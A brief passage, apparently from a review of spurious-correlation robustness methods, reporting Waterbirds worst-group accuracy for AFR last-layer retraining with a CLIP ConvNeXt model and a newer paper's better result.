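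More recent results are similar. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds for AFR, using a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt image encoder. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on pictures that an earlier classifier got wrong. The paper's own method did better, and its accuracy was nearly the same when the training split contained no conflicting pictures.
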